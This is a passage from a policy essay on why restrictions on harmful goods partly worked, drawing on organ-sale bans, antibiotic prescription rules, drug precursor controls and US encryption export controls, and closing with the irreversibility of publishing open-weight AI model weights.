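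Supporters of the Declaration of Istanbul relied instead on surgeons' need for their colleagues' respect. *Putting a stop to organ trafficking and tourism* (Honey, 2009) describes plans to agree rules with medical societies, drug companies and research funders, and to work with journals, so that doctors involved in the trade would lose their standing. The Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group's *Resources* page includes a policy for scientific meetings. Researchers must attest that their data come from work that complies with the Declaration, and organisers should not invite speakers known to violate it, except to debate the Declaration's merits.

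Doctors had not always objected to the trade. Mohamed Sayegh, who helped draft the Declaration, told a conference that he had once seen no problem with a sale that gave one person a kidney and another some badly needed money. He also said that the Declaration would not end trafficking.

Within four weeks of the summit, the Philippine health secretary barred foreigners from receiving kidneys from living Filipinos who were not their relatives. In 2010 the World Health Assembly endorsed principles calling for a ban on buying and selling organs. A 2014 Council of Europe treaty requires countries that ratify it to make organ trafficking a crime.

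The Declaration seems to have spread and strengthened a professional standard that was already changing national laws. Pakistan banned the trade in November 2007, and *How did organ donation in Israel become a club membership model?* dates the Israeli law to 24 March 2008, several weeks before the summit. Doctors had already been pressing both governments to act.

### Israel and the Philippines

Padilla, Danovitch and Lavee (2013), in *Impact of legal measures prevent transplant tourism*, describe what happened in Israel and the Philippines as a natural experiment. The number of Israelis who received a kidney abroad fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011, and the number of foreigners who received one in the Philippines fell from 531 in 2007 to two in 2011.

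The Israeli comparison exaggerates the change because it sets the highest year against the lowest. *Effect of a legal initiative on deceased and living donor kidney* compares three-year periods and still finds that transplants abroad fell by more than two thirds, from a median of 143 a year in 2006–2008 to fewer than 45 in 2009–2011. Transplants inside Israel rose at the same time, so the ban did not simply leave patients without kidneys.

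However, other things changed besides the insurance rule. The law also reimbursed living donors for their costs (Berzon, 2018, *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*). A charity called Matnat Chayim began matching volunteers with patients, and arranged 463 of the 1,032 living kidney donations between 2009 and 2016. Nearly all of its volunteers were Orthodox Jews. Patients who could get a kidney at home had less reason to travel, and there were fewer places to buy one abroad because Pakistan and the Philippines had barred foreign buyers.

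The law's best-known measure, which gives registered organ donors priority if they need a transplant, explains little of the fall because it took effect only in April 2012. The loss of insurance money was probably a major cause, since it affected every insured patient at once, but the figures don't distinguish its effect from those of the other changes.

Transplants to foreigners in the Philippines had risen from 40 in 2002 to more than 500 in 2007, so an existing downward trend cannot explain the later drop. The government had already tried and failed to limit foreigners to 10% of transplants. The leading public kidney hospital complied, but several others ignored the limit. A ban is easier to enforce than a quota because a single foreign patient with an unrelated Filipino donor is enough to prove a violation.

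Patients and their supporters soon asked for exemptions. The health department granted some on humanitarian grounds, and foreign diplomats endorsed several applications, sometimes certifying that the donor and patient were related. The Philippine Society of Nephrology warned that this set a bad precedent, and the social welfare secretary, a doctor, publicly criticised the health officials. The exemptions did not reopen the trade. The national registry recorded only three transplants from unrelated living donors to foreigners in 2009 and two in each of the next two years, though these figures would not include any that hospitals concealed.

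The Philippine rules did much less to stop sales between Filipinos. In 2007, 313 of the 510 Filipinos who received a kidney got it from an unrelated living donor. The order forbade payment in these cases too, but reports of payments, coercion and illegal detention continued. Hospitals can identify foreign patients by their passports, but they have no document to check for whether a patient has paid a supposed family friend for a kidney.

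Some doctors had also taken part in the trade, selling foreigners a complete package and finding the donor themselves. In a 2007 survey of 311 paid donors, 24% said a doctor had handed them the money. Surgeons can't be relied on to turn away paid donors if their fee depends on finding a seller.

### Pakistan's fall and partial recovery

By 2007 Pakistan was the world's largest centre for this trade. Rizvi, Naqvi and colleagues (2010), in *Pakistan Abolishes Kidney Market and Ushers in a New Era*, give the following approximate figures:

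| Kidney transplants in Pakistan | Per year before the ban | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners, paid donor | 1,500 | Very few |
| Pakistanis, paid donor | 500 | Very few |
| Pakistanis, donor from the family | 500 | Most of the 871 |
| Total | 2,500 | 871 |

The November 2007 ordinance limited living donation mainly to close relatives and required hospitals to report every transplant within 48 hours. Offenders faced ten years in prison. Doctors who had profited from the trade tried to have the rules relaxed, first in parliament and then in a religious court, where they argued that the ban discriminated against Muslims from other countries. Both attempts failed, and parliament unanimously made the ban permanent in 2010.

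Rizvi and colleagues, whose hospital led the campaign for the ban, reject claims that patients were dying because donors had become scarce. But by their own figures, transplants for Pakistanis seem to have fallen from about 1,000 a year to 871. If hardly any of the 871 involved payment, though, unpaid transplants rose by roughly 370, replacing about three quarters of the 500 that Pakistani patients had previously paid for. The ban contributed to this rise, but so did the hospital, which offered free surgery, dialysis and medicines and tripled its dialysis capacity between 2005 and 2009.

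The trade later recovered somewhat, which *Paid Organ Donation* (2025) attributes to poor enforcement and corruption. *Barriers to Renal Transplant in Pakistan* (2025) cites an estimate that about half of the country's roughly 1,000 annual kidney transplants are illegal. That would be about 500 a year, a quarter of the number of paid transplants before the ban. The estimate is rough and may miss operations in secret clinics, but it suggests that much of the reduction has lasted for almost two decades.

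*Organ trade network busted* (Mughal, 2026) describes one such clinic, which investigators raided in Islamabad in October 2026. Investigators said the patient had paid 3 million rupees and the donor was to receive 340,000 (11%). The suspects allegedly operated in private houses but needed a hospital for tissue matching. The hospital tested only approved relatives, so the suspects allegedly forged referral letters and submitted donors' samples under relatives' names. When a patient's condition worsened, they sent the patient to another hospital. Even a clandestine network therefore needed ordinary hospitals before and after the operation, but the hospitals failed to stop it. *Another suspect held in kidney racket* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a further arrest in November.

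India, which banned the trade in 1994, has similar cases. The Hitavada's *Keralam organ trafficking racket operated under guise of medical tourism firm* (2026) reports that investigators suspect a company in Kerala of arranging organ sales from 2021 to 2026. Sellers allegedly received 500,000 to 1.5 million rupees, and patients paid 2 million to 3.5 million or more. Checks on a donor's motives can fail when the documents they rely on are forged, and the accused allegedly forged police certificates stating that the donors were acting out of altruism.

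### How little anyone knows about the size of the trade

A 2007 study by Yosuke Shimazono, which Albertsen still described in 2025 as the most comprehensive available, estimated that 5% of the world's organ transplants were commercial. The World Health Organization's estimate, which Honey reported in 2009, was about 10%. Both figures are too old to show whether the Declaration reduced the trade.

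*Assessing the Potential Impact of the Declaration of Istanbul 2008* (2020) tried to measure the change with an interrupted time series of Google search results from 25 countries. After 2008, reports of "organ trafficking" and "transplant tourism" fell, but reports of "kidney sale" and "kidney trade" rose. These reports are a poor measure of the trade itself, because people may write more about a crime when the police start catching those who commit it.

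*Kidneys for Sale?* (Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that bans can push the trade further underground, giving criminal brokers a larger role and exposing sellers to more violent recruitment. Sellers who risk prosecution are reluctant to report abuse, and courts have convicted almost no hospitals or medical staff. A ban can therefore reduce the number of sales while making the rest worse for the seller. Dropping penalties for sellers, but not for brokers and surgeons, would address part of this problem.

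### Are sellers harmed?

Supporters of a ban on payment usually argue that selling a kidney harms the seller, that poverty undermines the seller's consent, and that payment displaces unpaid donation.

Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. Rizvi and colleagues describe a survey of Pakistani sellers in which 93% had sold a kidney to pay off debts, but 88% reported no economic benefit afterwards. In a later study in the same area, a third of sellers had kidney function poor enough to put them at high risk of chronic kidney disease, and 27% had hepatitis C. Some of these problems probably existed before the operation, which would mean the clinics accepted people who should never have donated.

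One objection is that these people sold in an unregulated market. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor, who defends sales in *Stakes and Kidneys* (2005), argues that many of the abuses come from black markets, and that a legal market could enforce contracts and medical standards. Evidence from Iran partly supports this. *A fair exchange*, a 2023 argument for paying donors in England, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78% were satisfied and 22% regretted donating. Ambagtsheer and colleagues also find that Iranian sellers report less severe exploitation than sellers on black markets.

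Better treatment still doesn't remove the harm. More than one in five is a high rate of regret for an irreversible operation, and Iranian donors get only one year of medical cover. The evidence justifies banning the market Pakistan had, but it doesn't show that every form of payment would harm sellers as badly.

### Does poverty undermine consent?

The second claim is that someone desperate for money cannot freely agree to sell a kidney. Janet Radcliffe Richards and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 1998 that if poverty has left people with only bad options, removing the one they consider best makes matters worse. Mark Cherry, in *Kidney for Sale by Owner* (2005), adds that people have authority over their own bodies, so a government needs strong reasons to prevent a sale. Societies also let poor people take dangerous jobs that rich people refuse.

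Defenders of the ban can reply that sellers often misjudge whether selling will help them. Most of the Pakistani sellers were illiterate, and few escaped their debts. But this reply assumes that selling leaves them worse off. If a regulated sale left an informed seller better off, the seller's poverty alone would be a weak reason to forbid it.

Debra Satz makes a better argument in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), which is that a kidney market can harm people who do not want to sell. Once kidneys have a price, moneylenders can treat them as collateral, and borrowers who do not want to sell may face pressure to do so or find it harder to get a loan. This is a shared harm because it falls on people who never entered the market. It is plausible in rural Pakistan, where 69% of the sellers in the survey were bonded labourers working off debts to landlords. It is less plausible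 where the law protects borrowers, and a government could reduce the risk by paying donors in a form that creditors cannot seize.

### Does payment drive out donation?

People may be less willing to give a kidney to a relative who can buy one from a stranger. Saeed (2010), in *Current Challenges of Organ Donation Programs in Syria*, observed this among potential donors in Syria. In Pakistan, unpaid transplants rose after the ban. *Ten years of Israel's organ transplant law* reports that living donation in Israel doubled over eight years, although the charity and the reimbursement of donors' costs also contributed.

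The objection is that the total matters more than the number of free donations. Suppose that F people a year would donate without payment, that payment brings in P sellers, and that it causes a share c of the unpaid donors to drop out. The total with payment is

F · (1 − c) + P,

which is higher than F whenever P is greater than c · F. The Pakistani figures give a rough example. If 871 people would donate without payment but only 500 did so while the market existed, c was about 43%. The 500 paid donors more than made up for the 371 missing ones, so Pakistani patients received 129 more kidneys a year with the market than without it.

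This calculation attributes the whole rise in unpaid donation to the ban, so it probably overstates how many unpaid donors payment deterred. Even by this estimate, payment increased the number of transplants. But in a market as harmful as Pakistan's, 129 extra transplants surely did not justify 500 local sales and another 1,500 to foreigners.

There is less evidence on modest incentives in rich countries. Moeindarbari and Feizi (2022), in *Kidneys for Sale*, cite one study that found more donations between unrelated people after New York introduced a tax incentive, and another that found such laws too weak to increase organ donation. Jackson, Haugen and Segev (2022), in their own *Kidneys for Sale* commentary, note that most other estimates come from asking people what they would do if offered money.

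### Iran's regulated payments

Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A patient with no relative willing to donate registers with the local branch of the Kidney Foundation, a charity that takes no share of the price. Donors, who must be between 18 and 40, undergo medical tests and provide notarised consent from themselves and their families. The foundation pairs each donor with the first suitable patient on the list for that blood type. The two then negotiate a price above an official minimum, and in the city of Mashhad the payment passes through the foundation.

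The government pays for the operation and gives the donor a year of medical cover and a small reward of its own. It has never raised that reward, whose value fell from about $1,200 to about $150 by 2022, so the patient now covers most of the donor's payment.

Moeindarbari and Feizi examined 436 of these transactions in Mashhad between 2011 and 2018. The average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. Most of the sellers were young married men who needed money. The buyers were not especially rich, since 47% were unemployed, and the foundation helps poor patients to pay. It also warns potential sellers about the health risks and tries to find other ways to solve their financial problems, and most of them never have the surgery. In Shiraz, by contrast, officials forbade payments above the official rate, so buyers paid sellers the difference in secret.

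By the end of 2005, Iran had carried out about 19,600 kidney transplants, more than 15,000 of them with kidneys from living donors outside the family. The system's supporters often say that it eliminated the country's waiting list in 1999, but this is disputed. Moeindarbari and Feizi, who are sympathetic to the system, write that patients still wait for months. Ghahramani (2016), in *Paid Living Donation and Growth of Deceased Donor Programs*, concludes that the waiting list remains and that Iran has brokers and a black market too. *Incentives, kidney donation, and the myth of the Iranian waiting list*, a letter circulated by the Declaration's supporters, calls the claim that the list was eliminated "simply false" and compares Iranian patients' chances of a transplant unfavourably with those of Americans.

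Part of the disagreement is about what a waiting list measures. If 1,000 people a year develop kidney failure in each of two countries, the country with the shorter list may still treat fewer of them. In the first country, doctors might list 300 patients and 290 might receive a kidney, leaving ten waiting. In the second, doctors might list 900 and 500 might receive one, leaving 400. The first country has almost no waiting list, but its patients are much less likely to get a transplant. A short list in Iran is therefore weak evidence that payment met the need. The share of all patients with kidney failure who receive a transplant would be a better measure.

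Iran's experience does not settle whether payment drives out donation either. Very few donors in Mashhad gave a kidney for free. But paying living donors did not stop donation after death from expanding. A law approved it in 2000, and it then grew to more than half of the country's transplants.

Moeindarbari and Feizi suggest making the government the only buyer of kidneys. It would pay every donor the same amount and allocate kidneys by medical need, so poor sellers would no longer bargain with sick buyers. Ambagtsheer and colleagues, who oppose Iran's private payments, agree that this could reduce exploitation, though it would not address the poverty that leads people to sell.

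### Proposals to reward American donors

The End Kidney Deaths Act, a bill before the US Congress, resembles the single-buyer idea. It would give a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2687 (119th) Bill Overview*, the credit is refundable, so people who owe little tax would still receive the full $50,000, and it would apply to kidneys removed after 31 December 2026.

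The donor could not choose the recipient, so a rich patient could not use the scheme to buy a kidney. Spreading the money over five years makes the offer less tempting to someone with a loan due next week. The offer would still appeal most to people with low incomes, and it might discourage some people from donating to relatives, since they would get nothing for doing so. The Custodian Group lists an article from March 2025 whose title warns that the bill risks "irreversible harm" to organ donation.

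LegiScan's *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) page shows 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors but no progress since the House referred the bill to two committees in April 2025. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals would remove the costs of donating without offering a reward. According to the Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation*, one bill would give donors a tax credit of up to $5,000 for unreimbursed expenses. The Living Donor Protection Act would stop insurers from refusing cover to donors or charging them more. It got further than the other bills, and the National Kidney Foundation announced in *Living Donor Protection Act Reaches Senate HELP Committee Markup* that a Senate committee would consider it on 26 February 2026. These measures resemble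 the reimbursement that Israel introduced alongside its ban. They avoid most objections to payment because donors make no profit, but they would do little to attract people who were not already willing to donate.

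## Displacement, and the conditions under which restrictions held

Displacement occurs when a government restricts a good and its users or suppliers switch to another product, method, seller or country. Venezuelans, for example, could switch to penicillins, which pharmacies went on selling freely, and a drug producer can make the same drug from a different chemical. Every restriction described so far lost some of its effect in at least one of these ways. The size of the loss depends on how many people switch and what they switch to.

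### What is left after people switch

Suppose people use a harmful product 1,000 times a month, and a new rule blocks 80% of those uses. The other 200 continue as before. Of the 800 blocked uses, 70%, or 560, move to a substitute that is just as cheap, effective and harmful. Total use is then 760, so a rule that blocks 80% of uses reduces use by only 24%. In general,

net fall = b · (1 − s),

where b is the share of uses that the rule blocks and s is the share of blocked uses that move to the substitute.

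A regulator can use this calculation to decide where to put more effort. Tighter enforcement that raised the share of uses blocked (b) from 80% to 95% would increase the net fall from 24% to 28.5%. If b stayed at 80% but the regulator also restricted the substitute, so that only half of the blocked uses moved to it, the net fall would increase to 40%.

Few substitutes are equal to the original, and fewer people switch to one that costs more or works less well. If only 40% of blocked uses move, the net fall is 48%. The substitute may also be more or less harmful than the original. If it does h times as much harm per use, total harm falls by b · (1 − s · h). When 70% of blocked uses move to something half as harmful, harm falls by 52%. When the same 70% move to something one and a half times as harmful, harm rises by 4%. A ban that pushed most kidney sales to violent brokers could have this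 effect.

The share that switches also tends to grow, because people need time to find a substitute and learn to use it. If 30% of blocked uses have switched after six months, 70% after two years and 95% after five, the net fall shrinks from 56% to 24% and then to 4%. Data that end after six months would make the restriction look much more effective than it turns out to be.

### Painkillers instead of antibiotics

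Mexicans and Brazilians who could no longer buy antibiotics without a prescription could still buy something else for a cold. Santa-Ana-Tellez, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of over-the-counter sales restriction of antibiotics on substitution with medicines*, examined sales of painkillers and of cough and cold medicines from 2007 to early 2013. They used the same interrupted time series method as in their earlier work, and found these immediate changes when enforcement began:

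| Daily doses per 1,000 people | Mexico | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | −1.53 | −1.54 |
| Painkillers | +1.08 | +1.88 |
| Cough and cold medicines | +0.42 | No significant change |

It is probably a coincidence that the two Mexican increases add up to almost exactly the fall in antibiotics. Painkillers do not replace antibiotics dose for dose, and somebody who would have taken amoxicillin for a week might take ibuprofen for two days. The size of the switch is also uncertain. The plausible range for painkillers is 0.19 to 1.96 daily doses in Mexico and 0.19 to 3.57 in Brazil, where painkiller use was already climbing steeply. But in a separate test, sales of antibiotics and painkillers were related over time in both countries, which makes a real switch more likely.

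The researchers present this as an unintended harm of the rules, because people went on treating themselves without advice. Anti-inflammatory painkillers can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut, and cold medicines can be toxic to small children. But these risks fall mainly on the person who takes the medicine. Painkillers do not make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, so h is close to zero for the shared harm that the rules were meant to reduce, and the whole fall in antibiotic use counts towards reducing it.

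Doctors may have prescribed some of the extra painkillers. About 10% of Mexicans who sought medical care got it at the offices beside pharmacies, where a doctor might have prescribed a painkiller to a patient who had come for an antibiotic. The sales figures don't distinguish these patients from people who treated themselves.

### How drug producers adapt

A methamphetamine producer who loses a precursor has more to gain from finding a replacement than a person with a cold does. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) lists the producer's options as leaving the business, changing to a different chemical or method, or getting the old chemical by smuggling or theft. Production is likely to suffer for a while in any case, because a new method takes time to work efficiently.

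A substitute can start out worse and then improve, as happened in Mexico. In late 2005 the government began limiting pseudoephedrine imports to what lawful users needed, and in 2008 it banned nearly all use of the chemical. Producers turned to precursors related to P-2-P, which at first yielded weaker methamphetamine. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues studied how these less potent types spread in the United States. According to Giommoni, the most potent type became about 40% less common in American drug samples after the import limits, and treatment admissions fell by 11% in Texas and 12% in Mexico. Surveys found no fall in the number of American users, so part of the benefit may have come from people taking a weaker drug.

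That benefit has since disappeared. Samples that US authorities seized and analysed for DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) had an average purity of 95.5%, and their potency was equally high.

Global figures suggest that producers also sometimes return to chemicals they used before. The United Nations drugs office's data page *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that producers relied increasingly on the P-2-P family of chemicals between 2014 and 2021. Some of those chemicals then came under international control. After 2022, producers in some countries seem to have returned mainly to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized worldwide in 2024.

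These seizure figures depend on what officials look for as well as what producers use. Customs officers have little reason to stop a chemical that no law restricts, so it may appear in the data only after producers have begun to abandon it. The P-2-P family still dominates seizures in Mexico and Europe, while ephedrine and pseudoephedrine dominate in Africa and in East and South-East Asia. A few large seizures in Asia could therefore change the world total without any producer changing method.

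Falling seizures are just as hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2024, the reported quantity of seized precursors fell by 85%, while seizures of finished methamphetamine tripled. To explain the drop in precursor seizures, UNODC points to larger-scale production, moves to countries with weaker controls and changes in how governments report, rather than to successful controls.

*Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, finds that Mexico's recent tightening of monitoring and port inspections coincided with a visible decline in observed precursor shipments. It warns that smugglers can mislabel cargo, change routes or bribe officials. Mislabelled shipments would not be counted, so the actual decline may be smaller than the observed one. Trade records can also suggest displacement that never happened. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic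 Precursor Trade to Mexico* finds that some apparent transit hubs were only the places where companies had registered, and that the chemicals need not have passed through them.

Regulators have trouble keeping up with new substitutes. INCB, the board that monitors the United Nations drug treaties, received reports of more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals in its 2024 reporting period. Fewer than 15% of those chemicals were under international control. OFDT, the French drug observatory, describes growing use of "pre-precursors", chemicals that producers use to make precursors. Chemicals further back in the process tend to have more lawful uses, so restricting them would burden a larger number of innocent buyers.

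Production can move abroad even when nobody finds a new chemical. The Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, with no measurable effect on arrests or on hospital admissions for methamphetamine poisoning. Giommoni and colleagues cite the likely explanation that organised groups bought the medicines in neighbouring countries with looser rules. They also summarise Freylejer and Orr's study of the American state rules of 2004–2006. Without imports, those rules could have more than doubled the price of methamphetamine, but Mexican supplies removed between 62% and 83% of that effect. If the price would otherwise have doubled from $49 a gram, imports would have reduced the increase to between $8 and $19. Dobkin and colleagues studied the same rules and found an increase of at most $2.89, so the two studies disagree about whether any worthwhile part of the price effect survived.

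A regulator can sometimes restrict a substitute before producers come to depend on it. The United States began controlling the pure form of an important heroin-making chemical in 1989 and extended the controls to mixtures containing it in 2005. The 2005 rule had no detectable effect on heroin, apparently because producers were not using the mixtures. Evaluators counted it as a failure, but it may have kept producers from switching to the mixtures later. No study of past sales or prices could show that, because any switch it prevented would not appear in the data.

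The American rule of 2006 on a cocaine chemical is the best evidence that a lack of substitutes makes a restriction last, but it is weak evidence. Cocaine use fell by about a third after the rule and stayed down for years, but Giommoni gives two reasons to doubt that the rule was responsible. First, cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, yet the studies that credit the rule assume it affected prices there at once. Even a delay of six to twelve months would call their conclusions into question. Second, Colombia appointed a new defence minister in July 2006, who shifted anti-drug efforts from destroying crops to stopping production and trafficking. Cocaine seizures then rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26% over three years, and either change could have made cocaine scarcer.

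The evidence that producers adapt is much stronger for methamphetamine. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (2024) conclude that the controls were probably worthwhile at first but may not have remained so, as Reuter and Caulkins had warned.

### Why the three restrictions partly worked

Prescription rules, precursor controls and bans on paying for organs worked to the extent that they made a business or a professional refuse a request, and the person who made it could not easily find somebody else to agree. They worked only partly because many people did find somebody else, or found a substitute. Six conditions help to explain the difference:

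| Condition | Antibiotic prescription rules | Drug precursor controls | Bans on paying for organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intermediary that users cannot avoid | Partly. Another pharmacy may sell the drug. | Yes for bulk buyers in 1995. No for drug users after the retail rules, because of imports. | Mostly. A transplant needs a surgical team, but patients can travel. |
| An intermediary with a licence or income to lose | Yes, where inspectors enforce the rule. | Yes, especially registered suppliers. | Yes, though courts rarely convict doctors or hospitals. |
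| A good that is used up and must be bought again | Yes | Yes | Yes. Every new patient needs another kidney. |
| Few upstream suppliers | Not relevant to these rules, which applied to pharmacies. | Yes for pseudoephedrine. | No. Most healthy adults could sell a kidney. |
| A lawful route for legitimate users | Yes, but a poor one where doctors are scarce. | Yes, through limited purchases or a prescription. | Yes, but there are too few unpaid donors. |
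| Data that show whether the rule works | Good for sales, poor for resistance. | Good for illegal drugs, poor for explosives. | Good for foreign patients, poor for hidden payments. |

### Which conditions mattered most

Restrictions seem to have depended heavily on whether sellers had something to lose. Mexico is the clearest comparison, because its prescription law, pharmacies and doctors were the same before and after August 2010. The law had no visible effect on sales until that month, when pharmacy owners began to face heavy fines and possible closure. Antibiotic use then fell by about an eighth. The penalty has to be likely as well as large, since Chinese pharmacies mostly ignored a thirtyfold increase in the fine.

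A restriction achieves little, even when intermediaries obey it, if users can get the product elsewhere. The American rules on retail sales of precursor chemicals closed many small laboratories, but drug users bought Mexican methamphetamine instead. When the authorities acted against bulk suppliers in 1995, producers had no other source ready. Hospital admissions halved, but the drop lasted only until producers found a new supply.

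These two conditions depend on each other. A pharmacy that refuses a sale loses money only because the customer can go elsewhere, so strict enforcement against every pharmacy reduces what each one loses by refusing. Enforcement against half of the pharmacies in a town might mainly move customers to the other half.

Some restrictions had much larger effects because there were few upstream suppliers, as in 1995 and again in 2007, when Mexico closed a single company. Chile didn't need this condition to reduce antibiotic use by more than a third, because it worked through ordinary pharmacies. Having few suppliers didn't guarantee success either. Canada introduced licences for producers, importers and distributors of methamphetamine precursors in 2003, but hospital admissions involving methamphetamine then rose by about 20%. Nobody has explained this rise convincingly. One explanation is that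 large criminal groups replaced small producers and made a better product, but Giommoni notes that this fits badly with other research, which found a growing number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada over the same years.

A lawful way to obtain a restricted good affects the burden of the restriction, and probably how long the public will tolerate it, more than the restriction's immediate effect. Israel's insurance ban was easier to defend because transplants at home were rising. But people can also use any lawful route to evade the restriction. Illegal laboratories bought the medicines that the first American precursor law exempted, and Pakistani brokers allegedly passed off paid donors as relatives.

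Shared purchase records help only if somebody uses them, as Kentucky did to enforce a tighter limit. In Queensland, Australia, police found more laboratories after 90% of pharmacies had joined a shared recording system. The system may have failed, or the police may have become better at finding laboratories.

The six conditions leave out how easily an intermediary can recognise a harmful request. Philippine hospitals largely stopped transplants from unrelated Filipinos to foreigners, but reports of hidden payments between Filipinos continued. An intermediary that people cannot bypass and that fears punishment can still let harmful requests through because they look like harmless ones.

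With so few cases, any ranking of the conditions is partly a matter of judgment. These cases also can't show whether it matters that a good is used up, because antibiotics, precursors and kidneys all are, both where restrictions failed and where they held. Testing that condition would require a good that people can copy.

### Encryption software, a good that people can copy

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Banks and other companies need it to protect their data, but hostile governments and criminals can also use it to hide their messages. The US government restricted its export for decades. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the restriction worked and why it ended.

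Until 1996 the government classed most encryption products as munitions. An exporter needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was difficult for a company that sold through shops and resellers. Approval could take months. In 1992 the government agreed to a quicker process for some products with keys no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of finding a key by trying every possibility. A personal computer could then break a 40-bit key in about a month, and a 56-bit key would have taken about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long.

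The export rules made strong encryption less common within the United States too, although no law stopped Americans from using it there. A typical American computer company earned more than half of its revenue abroad. Making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, and it let foreign customers know they were getting the inferior product. Many companies therefore offered weak security to everybody. Financial Cryptography (2008), a blog, quotes the founder of a software firm, who recalled that most companies chose to sell "broken products" to foreign customers. His own firm hired programmers abroad to develop the software.

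The large software companies were effective gatekeepers because they had a great deal of income to lose and most of their customers took whatever security came with the product. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls held back the widespread use of encryption for about forty of their fifty years. This was valuable to intelligence agencies even though some people had strong encryption. The agencies' equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, and an encrypted message stood out as interesting if hardly anybody else used encryption.

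The controls did much less to stop people who looked for strong encryption. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because the US Constitution protects freedom of the press.

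Activists used the same method for a later version. According to the Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, they took 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form. The result appeared on a University of Oslo website in August 1997. A Dutch site had already posted the code without claiming that the export was legal, according to a newsletter report, IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. The scanning project gave people abroad a copy they could defend in court, but people who only wanted the program could already get it.

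This could not have happened with a precursor. If customs officers stop 99% of 500 equal shipments of a chemical, the supply falls by 99%. If they stop 99% of 500 attempts to take a program abroad, five copies get through, and one is enough to supply the world. The chance of stopping all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A chemical producer also has to get past the controls again for each new batch, while someone with a working copy of a program doesn't need another.

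Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. The paper also describes Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier. It entered the online banking software market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and then won half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the export rules had cost American companies much more than encryption sales.

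An industry coalition, Americans for Computer Privacy, partly funded the survey. The count does not prove that the rules caused the growth, because the spread of the internet would have increased demand for encryption anyway. Still, buyers abroad clearly had alternatives by 1999.

The US government pressed other governments to impose similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, to exempt mass-market encryption products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. Each country could still apply the agreement as it chose. After reports that the United States and its allies were intercepting commercial communications in Europe, European governments became more interested in protecting their messages than in helping to restrict encryption.

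At home, online shops and banks increasingly needed strong encryption, and the rules offered no adequate legal way to meet that need. In 1998 the government allowed freer export of products with 56-bit keys, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. The government itself wanted to buy commercial software with good security, but companies had little reason to make it if they could not export it. Programmers also increasingly shared source code on the internet, often in loose international groups with no company that the government could license or punish.

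In 1999 a bill to loosen the export controls on encryption passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The government announced in September that it would make similar changes, and new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could now export most widely sold products after a single review, whatever the key length. People who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the authorities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a senator called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support in Congress or the administration and gave up within weeks.

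In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, an essay about AI, Muffett lists encryption among the things nobody managed to control. Muffett is right about the spread of copies but overlooks the decades when export rules kept most people from using strong encryption. A rule that changes what large companies sell can substantially reduce harm caused by millions of ordinary users, but when the harm comes from a few determined people, the rule mostly inconveniences everyone else.

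When the government relaxed its encryption controls in 2000, it kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). These sales are easier to control than a free download because the seller usually knows who the customer is and often provides support after the sale.

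## Open-weight models: the decision to publish

After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot refuse later users the way a company selling strong encryption can refuse a foreign army's next order. Anyone can download the weights, copy them and pass them on, and every copy works as well as the first. Websites that offer the weights can later remove them, and companies that run models can turn customers away, but each controls only its own service. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which one organisation decides who can have the model.

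### One decision instead of millions

A pharmacist decides about each customer separately, whereas a developer who publishes a model's weights decides for everyone at once. If the pharmacist wrongly serves one in ten of the people she should refuse, she has still kept the drug from the other nine, and she can be stricter tomorrow. If publishing the weights is a mistake, the people who most want to misuse the model can download it the same day, and refusing later downloads does not take it away from them.

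Use does not exhaust the good either, so someone who has a model's weights never needs to go back to the developer.

Developers can attach licence conditions to a download but have little power to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Stopping downloads of a harmful model after publication can still slow its spread, and offering a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Both steps work best on ordinary users, who mostly want whatever is newest and easiest to find, but a person who wants the old model because of its faults will keep it.

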